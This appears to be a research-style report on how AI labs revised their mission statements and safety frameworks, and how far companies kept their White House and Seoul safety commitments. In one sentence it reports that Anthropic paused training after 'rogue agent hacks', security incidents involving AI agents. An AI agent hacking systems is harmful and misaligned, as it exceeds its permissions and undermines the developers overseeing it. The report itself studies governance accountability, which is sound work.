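The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models. A critic responding to *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared the private assurance with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic claimed "new industry benchmarks". But OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, and a small lead over it on some tests might not count as a meaningful advance. The word "meaningfully" would have made even a written version of this promise hard to enforce.

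By 2026 the evidence was clearer. Bloomberg reported in June that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in several areas. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that their rivalry may have sped up the generative AI boom, and Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) argued that their split had created a race towards ever more powerful models. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

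If Amodei did make the private promise, Anthropic has abandoned it. The written statement is harder to judge, because Anthropic could still be withholding its capabilities research while releasing products that push other labs to go faster. But Anthropic's example from 2022 suggests a stricter standard than the statement's wording does. It held a model back that year because the model was too far ahead of the public state of the art, and the same reasoning would be a reason to hesitate before releasing one that leads the field.

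Anthropic has sometimes accepted delays. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. Amodei has also called on the whole industry to slow down, and two months later he announced the six-week delay to the company's next model. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). So the company may sincerely wish that AI would advance more slowly while doing a great deal to speed it up, and outsiders can learn very little from the wish alone.

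### Google DeepMind's mission

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. For years its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said its mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By the early 2020s, the mission on DeepMind's website was to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

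DeepMind's edits went in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. It started with a scientific goal, then added who should benefit, and later "responsibly". But the older wording was arguably easier to test, because scientists could at least debate whether a lab had solved intelligence, whereas a lab can choose its own standard for "responsibly".

Google can also change the mission at any time. Its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so the lab has no public benefit purpose comparable to the one in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation.

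Google DeepMind's defenders often cite AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, because the lab made the predictions freely available to scientists. Critics tend to cite Google's AI Principles, a separate document with more specific clauses, because the mission is so broad. Even if Google started charging for access to the AlphaFold database, the lab could say that the income paid for other beneficial research. As with Anthropic, only something extreme, such as releasing a system that its own staff had found dangerous, would clearly violate the mission.

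### Do missions survive because they rule out little?

The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns offer a small test of this explanation, because for several years they included both phrases that constrained the company and phrases that didn't. OpenAI dropped the promise to share its plans and capabilities openly after two years, and it dropped the phrase about financial return after taking billions from investors. The idea of benefiting humanity survived all five revisions. This pattern would be expected if phrases last when they don't require the company to do anything specific.

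An early version of OpenAI's website supports the same conclusion. On its mission page, OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to withhold some technologies for safety. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had built the model and gave competition as one of its reasons. Readers could recognise this as a breach because the promise had named something OpenAI would not do.

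The word "safely" fits the pattern less well, because OpenAI dropped it even though it is about as vague as "benefit". One possible reason is that even a vague word can create legal risk. Ebrahim noted that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products, including wrongful death claims, and a plaintiff could quote a promise to build AI safely. OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason, and it may simply have wanted to use the same mission sentence everywhere.

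Legal protection could also explain why some missions last. A US charity can't freely abandon the purpose its money was given for, and Anthropic would have to amend its certificate of incorporation to change its stated purpose. DeepMind, which faced neither restriction, replaced its slogan. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI rewrote the mission description in its tax returns five times without losing its tax exemption.

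Three labs are too few to separate these explanations properly. The better evidence is how much the labs' conduct has changed while their mission statements stayed nearly the same. OpenAI's mission sentence has hardly changed since 2018, when the company was a nonprofit with no outside investors. Anthropic's purpose was much the same when it held Claude back in 2022 as when it overtook OpenAI in 2026. Both companies could reverse course again without rewording their missions.

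### What a mission can still do

A mission statement can influence people even if it rules out little. According to the New Yorker, early employees took large pay cuts to join OpenAI because they believed in its mission, and such employees can object when the company departs from it.

In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to raise money by playing national governments against each other. One employee, Page Hedley, recalled the premise as "what if we sold it to Putin?" The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it, and Hedley thought Altman worried more about losing staff than about causing a war. Even without a precise rule, the employees could see that auctioning a dangerous technology to rival powers was incompatible with benefiting humanity.

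Courts can use a mission in much the same way. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents disclosed for the trial revealed extensive dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders had personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company part-owned by Altman, Brockman and another director. Outsiders would have found this very hard to discover themselves. A vague mission can therefore make a company's conduct more visible if it gives somebody grounds to sue.

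Public benefit corporations are harder to challenge. Under Delaware law, directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest meet their duty to balance competing interests unless they make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. That standard allows many questionable decisions. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so most of the people Anthropic exists to benefit can't sue.

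An outsider can learn little about a lab's conduct from the survival of its mission statement if labs that don't follow their missions usually keep the wording too. Suppose that 95 percent of labs that follow their missions keep the wording, and so do 90 percent of labs that don't, because keeping it is easy. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is following its mission, seeing that the wording has survived should raise that probability to only about 51 percent.

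As long as nearly every lab can easily keep its mission statement, an outsider can learn more about a lab's conduct from the phrases it removes than from the ones it keeps. On the same invented figures, 5 percent of faithful labs and 10 percent of the others drop the wording, so seeing a lab drop it should lower the probability that it is faithful from 50 percent to 33 percent. An innocent explanation, such as tidying up inconsistent documents, would weaken the inference.

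## When a lab revises a policy, do the specific clauses go first?

Some of the phrases OpenAI cut from its mission had ruled something out. Policy documents allow a closer look at this pattern because they are longer and usually mix exact clauses with vague ones. When a lab revises a policy, the same executives can change any clause, at the same time and under the same commercial pressure. So if the exact clauses go and the vague ones stay, a new chief executive or a tight budget can't explain the difference.

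Clauses in one document still differ in stringency, and labs tend to write exact prohibitions about things they might otherwise do. Vague clauses are also harder to weaken. An editor can change "test every six months" to "test every twelve months", but can do little to "test appropriately" except delete it. The comparison also shows only whether the text survives, not whether the lab follows it.

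### Google's AI Principles

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that the company then let lapse, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The original *AI Principles* listed seven broad objectives, such as being "socially beneficial", and four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced both lists with three tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. The table compares the two versions.

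| 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|
| No technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| No weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people | Nothing |
| No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence to align with international law and human rights |
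| Opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |
| Notice and consent, with control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Avoid unfair bias | Avoid unfair bias |

Google deleted the ban on weapons, which was the most exact item on its list of forbidden applications. It kept the test of benefits against risks, which it applies to itself, almost unchanged. The smaller edits follow the same pattern. The new text omits the words "appeal" and "consent", and a user could have asked Google for an appeal or a consent form under the old one.

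But the surveillance clause was about as vague as the one on human rights. Both relied on international norms that Google didn't identify, yet Google deleted the first and kept a softer form of the second. A better explanation is that the two deleted clauses ruled out particular customers, the armed forces and intelligence agencies that buy weapons and surveillance systems. A company can promise to respect international law and still bid for their contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. This suggests that growing military demand mattered more than the wording of any one clause.

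Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now had their own principles. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democratic governments and companies should work together on AI that "supports national security". It noted that its product policies still prohibited some uses. The post introduced the three new tenets without mentioning the deleted list. In his *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions*, Senator Markey objected to the "vague language" that had replaced the list.

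Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google made the change weeks into Donald Trump's new presidency. The weapons clause had lasted more than six and a half years, even though Google had warned from the start that the list "may evolve". A specific clause can evidently last a long time while keeping it is little burden to the company, or while employees and the public still remember why it exists.

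### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, the main promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

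Anthropic weakened this promise in stages. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, prints the versions side by side. In the 2023 text, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling, delaying deployment or both whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using temporary measures that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve. The changelog for version 2.0 didn't mention this change.

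Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept a narrower pause. Anthropic said it would stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed its stronger security standard until that standard was in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed this too. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The new promise is weaker, and it is also harder to check because the trigger depends on what rivals have built in private.

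Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the new policy that it had learned a lot about the old one's benefits and shortcomings. In a passage that Zhu quotes, the company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable, and preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that a careful lab that stops by itself gives up its influence, and someone less careful builds the dangerous model anyway.

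*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The older text supports this, so the pause was never as firm as many people believed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, records that Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

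Critics reply that a conditional promise fails in the situation that made the original promise valuable. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The review found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. If each lab may relax its safeguards whenever a rival does, each can use another as its excuse, and the reviewers expected a race to the bottom. A promise to slow down only when comfortably ahead gives outsiders little assurance in a race this close, though Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone wouldn't stop the race.

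The review, which WBUR covered in its July radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), rests on grades from seven experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. The panel's finding about pause pledges is easy to check against the texts, but the panel didn't compare exact clauses with vague ones.

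The pause promise named an action, but Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, so the promise's removal is better evidence about stringency than about specificity. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 promise in the same policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer was exact, easy to check and undemanding. The post survived every revision, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic credit for it in 2026.

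Version 3.0 also replaced one exact clause with another. Anthropic had promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The new clause is easier to verify because outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, whereas they couldn't have measured effective compute inside Anthropic. However, the new schedule doesn't require earlier reports when models improve faster.

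Anthropic's conduct has since diverged from its written policy. It delayed pretraining its next model in November 2026, nine months after deleting its promise to pause, and no clause about a particular threshold required the delay.

### What happened to the numbers?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One level concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, seven months later, a model reached it only if it had been used this way and progress was "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

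DeepMind removed the base along with the number. If AI progress in 2025 was already running at 1.5 times the average for 2020 to 2024, a doubling from the old base would take it to 2 times that average, while a doubling from the 2025 rate would take it to 3 times. DeepMind can now use either base and decide how much acceleration is substantial.

According to Zhu, DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Deleting "can" may matter more than deleting "2x". A model that was able to double the pace of research would have reached the old threshold before anyone used it for research, whereas the new wording requires the acceleration to have happened.

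The "e.g." made the number an example rather than a strict limit, and no outsider could have measured how fast research was moving inside Google. Still, critics could cite the figure. If Google's researchers had said publicly that AI had doubled their pace, DeepMind would have found it awkward under the old wording to deny that the threshold was close.

Stelling and colleagues list other edits in the same revision. DeepMind replaced the three named councils that would oversee its decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It shortened a list of what its monitoring of released models would draw on to "post-market monitoring". It had also said it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and changed this to "may" update them if it deems this necessary.

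Naming the councils demanded little of Google, so stringency doesn't explain why it removed the names. Perhaps Google was reorganising its committees and didn't want to amend the framework every time. If so, the clause was more likely to be revised simply because its exact wording included more details that could go out of date. Even so, the edit left outsiders unable to tell who was responsible for a decision.

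Other companies changed numerical clauses too. The table gives five examples, all from passages that Zhu reproduces.

| Company and date of revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Progress accelerating substantially from historical rates |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months |
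| Anthropic, February 2026 | Assess a model after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| xAI, June 2026 | Keep the rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a test called MASK | Apply acceptance criteria, without a number, to each risk |
| Naver, July 2026 | Aim to evaluate systems quarterly, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Apply separate criteria for context, use case and impact |

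DeepMind, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, removed their numbers. Microsoft kept a number but loosened it, and Anthropic replaced one number with another. These examples show that little prevents a lab from changing or removing a number in its safety framework. They can't show how often labs remove numbers, because Zhu reproduces passages that changed and leaves out most of those that didn't.

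A number can also set a very low standard. Under xAI's old criterion, a model could be deployed even if it gave dishonest answers 49 percent of the time on the test. Removing that figure made the framework less specific, but it's hard to say it made it much less strict.

Vague clauses disappeared as well. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but didn't specify how much access or for whom. Version 2, from April 2025, has only a clause that lets OpenAI use third-party evaluations at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covers this change. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI also dropped what it had called a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk.

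OpenAI was more open about another change. It gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and listed this in the changelog. Meta also disclosed a similar change in April 2026. Its earlier framework prohibited releasing a model in its "high" risk category. The new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and Meta's changelog describes the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old clause contained no number, but it was one of the plainest instructions in any framework, whereas the new one depends on Meta's judgment of its own safeguards.

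Most frameworks had few exact limits that a revision could remove. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on the criterion for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Companies mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without describing what would qualify.

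### How often do clauses weaken?

To tell whether exact clauses weaken unusually often, we need to know how often clauses weaken in general. *Silent Revision* comes closest to measuring this. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, except three that could not be found. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, following each commitment from the older text to the newer one. The comparison produced 710 entries, including new commitments.

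Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that the company will or may follow some practice, from "must" down to "could". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Changes that strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another counted as weakenings, and without them the figure is 70 percent.

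| Revision | Commitments before | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

The 75 percent is a share of the commitments that changed. The older versions in all twelve pairs contained about 536 commitments, so a given commitment had about a 43 percent chance of weakening in a given revision. Exact clauses should have weakened clearly more often than that if they weaken first, and less often if they last longest. Zhu sorted commitments by subject, such as security or governance, but not by how exact they were, so the study didn't test either prediction. Zhu does remark that clauses on thresholds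 repeatedly lost their numbers, and someone could use the published data to run the test.

The table also gives a reason to put less weight on the loss of Anthropic's pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of 69 commitments, or 81 percent. A clause picked at random would probably have been weakened, removed or moved too, so the pause's removal is weak evidence about whether its wording was to blame. DeepMind's version 3.0 is more informative because about half of the earlier commitments were not weakened.

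Zhu also found that companies were more likely to disclose strengthenings than weakenings in their own accounts of policy changes, such as changelogs and blog posts. For each change, coders checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Among changes where the company had published an account, readers would not have learned this for 70 percent of weakenings, against 52 percent of strengthenings.

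That gap depends on what counts as disclosure. Companies often named the general subject of a change, for example by reporting that they had adjusted their safeguard requirements, but gave too little detail for a reader to notice that the policy had been weakened. If such partial mentions count as disclosure, the gap nearly disappears, with companies leaving out 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings.

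A system built on Claude first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, one of which needed correcting. The model then coded every entry again in three fresh runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

Zhu was the only person who coded anything independently, so the models may share a misreading that another human would have caught. The two additional models agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become stronger or weaker, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had disclosed the change, which is below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The 75 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the comparison of 70 with 52.

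The policies Claude coded include those of Anthropic, its developer. There is little sign that the coding favored the company. Anthropic's revisions had some of the highest shares of weakening, and excluding them lowers the overall share from 75 to 67 percent.

Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from fewer revisions, since only DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during most of the study. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. Both companies' scores fell on several criteria. Stelling and colleagues caution that a lab might simplify its public text while improving its internal practices. Zhu used some of the same examples to calibrate the coding,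 so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

### Commitments that became stronger

DeepMind loosened its policy in September 2025 but tightened much of it in its next revision, version 3.1, from April 2026. That revision strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven new ones. Readers could identify eight of the ten strengthened commitments from the changelog, but none of the six weakened ones. Meta's April 2026 revision also strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened.

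By Zhu's count, companies also added 173 commitments across the twelve revisions, including 57 by Meta and 26 in Anthropic's version 3.0. Together, the additions and strengthened commitments outnumber the 230 weakenings. But counting gives every clause equal weight, even though a promise to stop training a dangerous model matters more than several promises to write reports about it.

Specificity alone doesn't seem to explain which clauses Anthropic removed and which it added. The company removed a promise about when it would stop, and added a roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external reviews of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers these additions in separate sections, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. The new clauses are often exact, and outsiders can check many of them, but they rarely prevent Anthropic from training or selling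 a model.

Large revisions may also be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Zhu traced a smaller update to Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that four commitments had weakened, one was new, and 56 had stayed the same. Both exact and vague clauses usually survive an update like that, and are at risk when a company reconsiders the whole document.

### Do the new laws reward vaguer wording?

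Until recently a lab could ignore its own framework without breaking any law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, changed this for large developers in January 2026. They must publish a framework, and if they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

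The company still writes most of the text that legally binds it. Suppose a lab plans to run certain tests about every six months. If its framework says "every six months" and one round is four weeks late, the lab has broken its own rule and might have to pay. Even if the lab intends to test twice a year, a cautious lawyer would recommend writing "regularly" instead, because a four-week delay would then hardly matter.

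Under the cost and detection model, the law raises the penalty for breaching a pledge but adds little to the penalty for revising it, since a company can loosen a clause and publish its reasons. This makes exact clauses riskier to keep in a framework than vague ones. The fine itself is small. OpenAI reported revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year for 2025, which is $1 million in less than half an hour. A lab would probably worry more about an investigation or a court case.

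European rules leave less room for vagueness. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets criteria their frameworks must meet. Zhu reports that signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Because the office receives every version, it can ask why a developer removed a number.

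A legal minimum can nevertheless lead a lab to weaken a promise that went further. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, the interval in the European code, and wrote in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The clause is still exact and easy to check, but it now requires these discussions only half as often.

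Some labs also keep separate documents for regulators. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of the Responsible Scaling Policy and into a Frontier Compliance Framework. The old text described independent validation of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by industry-renowned experts. The new text says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". We would expect this loosening if legal liability makes companies careful about details, although Anthropic hasn't given that as its reason.

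There is no sign yet of a general rush to loosen frameworks since SB 53 took effect. Weakenings made up 78 percent of material changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before that date and 72 percent in later ones. The comparison covers few companies, and a weaker commitment isn't always a vaguer one. Some labs may also have loosened their wording in 2025, when they could anticipate the law.

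The duty to justify revisions hasn't made them easier to follow either. Before the law took effect, readers could not fully identify 60 percent of material changes (including new commitments) from companies' accounts. Afterwards, the figure was 67 percent. A company can sincerely explain a new approach to safeguards without listing the twenty clauses it altered. Zhu therefore proposes that laws require a list of every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing each edit in several smaller revisions, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0.

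Such a list would show when a lab had removed a number like DeepMind's "2x". It wouldn't encourage labs to publish numbers in the first place, and might discourage them, because a company that had only promised to test "regularly" would have nothing to report. Legislators who want exact promises would have to specify some of the details themselves, such as how often companies must test and which results they must publish.

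## Are checkable commitments kept more often across many AI companies?

The revisions to safety frameworks are changes in wording, and most come from a few labs. Two sets of voluntary commitments show how a wider range of companies acted. Companies made the first set to the White House, mostly in 2023, and the second around the Seoul summit in 2024. The signatories of each set promised roughly the same things, so one can compare how often the same companies kept different promises.

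Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them. Checkability helped less than the durability argument predicts, and companies often failed to keep promises that anyone could check.

### The White House commitments

Scores varied widely around the 53 percent average. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with 25 of the 30 items and Apple with four. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. These six averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

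The promises differed even more than the companies did. The table counts how many companies earned credit for ten of the 30 items.

| Promise | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 10) | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a body that works on AI safety | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Report what models can do | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
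| Include AI in an existing bug bounty | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Set up a bounty, contest or prize for AI flaws | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Advance AI safety research | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Protect children | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 16 companies earned credit for joining a safety body because they belonged to a consortium set up under the US AI Safety Institute, a government agency. This promise is among the most specific and easiest to check, but also among the least demanding. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are also concrete and public, but half of the companies earned no credit for either promise about them.

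The vague promises had equally mixed results. Twelve companies earned credit for advancing safety research, but none for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic earned no credit for asking about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, because Wang and colleagues decided that this hadn't improved the public's understanding of AI.

Companies scored an average of 55 percent on the four vague promises about risks to society and 34 percent on the two concrete promises about bounties. Taken at face value, this supports the prediction that specific pledges fail first.

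### How far can the scores be trusted?

Part of that gap comes from how Wang and colleagues scored vague promises. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta received a passing score for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

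A company could pass a vague item with one good action, but the scoring could be much stricter for a detailed promise, which a company could fail through a single omission. The companies had agreed to give significant attention to five kinds of risk when red-teaming their models (testing them by attacking them). Amazon described repeated rounds of red-teaming but got no credit for covering the listed risks, because nothing it published mentioned tests of self-replication or of how its systems use tools.

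A score of zero is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it was therefore scored as if it had not. This most obviously affects the security of model weights, which had the lowest average score of the eight commitments.

That average is uncertain because the paper puts it at 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, though security ranks last with either figure. Palantir's score appears to account for the difference. The score tables show it passing all three security items, while the text lists it among the companies that passed none. Counting Palantir as zero gives 8 passes out of 48, or 17 percent, and counting it in full gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9 percent.

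The ambiguity is much smaller where the promise was to publish something. If a company promised a public report and a careful search can't find one, the company has very likely broken the promise. Seven of the 30 items are of this kind. Four cover a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Companies passed 55 of 64 scores on these items, or 86 percent. The other three cover safety evaluations, risks to society, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies passed only 17 of 48 scores on those, or 35 percent.

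A missing report is equally visible in all seven cases, and none of the seven promises contains a number. The gap probably exists because some reports are more burdensome than others. Companies describe their models' capabilities and uses in ordinary product documents, but to report a safety evaluation, a company has to run one and then publish results that might embarrass it. The companies had promised to publish dangerous-capability results only as far as was responsible, which allowed them to withhold some results.

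Bounty programmes are similarly easy to check, because they must be public to attract reports. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its commitment, but it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no credit. Meta counted the information it published about its models as "information sharing", but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what a company makes public.

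Some of the zeros may not be breaches. The companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than any then available, and those that signed that September only about models more powerful than their own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without testing whether the promises covered it, so a company with no covered model could score badly without breaking a promise.

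OpenAI's top score is little evidence of whether it kept pledges that outsiders can't check. The scores cover evidence up to the end of 2024, and in the first months of that year OpenAI was turning down its Superalignment team's requests for compute. Its pledge of compute to that team wasn't on the White House list, and a search of OpenAI's own publications would not have exposed the shortfall even if it had been.

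These scores are now two years old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is newer, but it grades general safety practices and doesn't rescore the White House commitments, so it can't show, for example, whether more companies now publish their safety evaluations. Axios reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The same three companies had led the 2024 scoring, in a different order. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

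### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a clear deadline, the February 2025 AI summit in France. Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories.

In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found twelve published frameworks. Its December update, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed the same twelve companies. The table combines both lists with METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

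| Record by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, and xAI in draft |
| Published later | None, apart from xAI's final version |
| Published something related but narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

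Twelve of 20 signatories, or 60 percent, kept the promise by the deadline or within a few weeks of it, if xAI's draft counts. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reach the same total and report that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), however, credits one of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), with a published framework, which would raise the count to 13.

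The deadline probably changed what some companies did. METR's comparison in August 2024 covered three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its March 2025 update added nine. If the prospect of a visible failure influences companies, more of them would likely publish frameworks around the due date.

But by METR's count, none of the companies that missed the deadline published a framework between March and December 2025. The missing documents were public knowledge throughout. Within two weeks of the summit's opening, the watchdog The Midas Project had published a tracker and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had fallen short of some part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). In the cost and detection model, *q* was close to one for these companies, so *L*,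 the loss from being seen to break the pledge, must have been small. Some of them may also have thought that their models weren't advanced enough to need a framework.

### What did the companies publish?

The companies had also promised to set risk thresholds and to stop if they couldn't stay below them. METR's comparison lets readers count how many had written these promises into their frameworks by December 2025.

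Of the twelve frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So 60 percent of the signatories had published a framework, but only 30 percent had published one with all these central elements.

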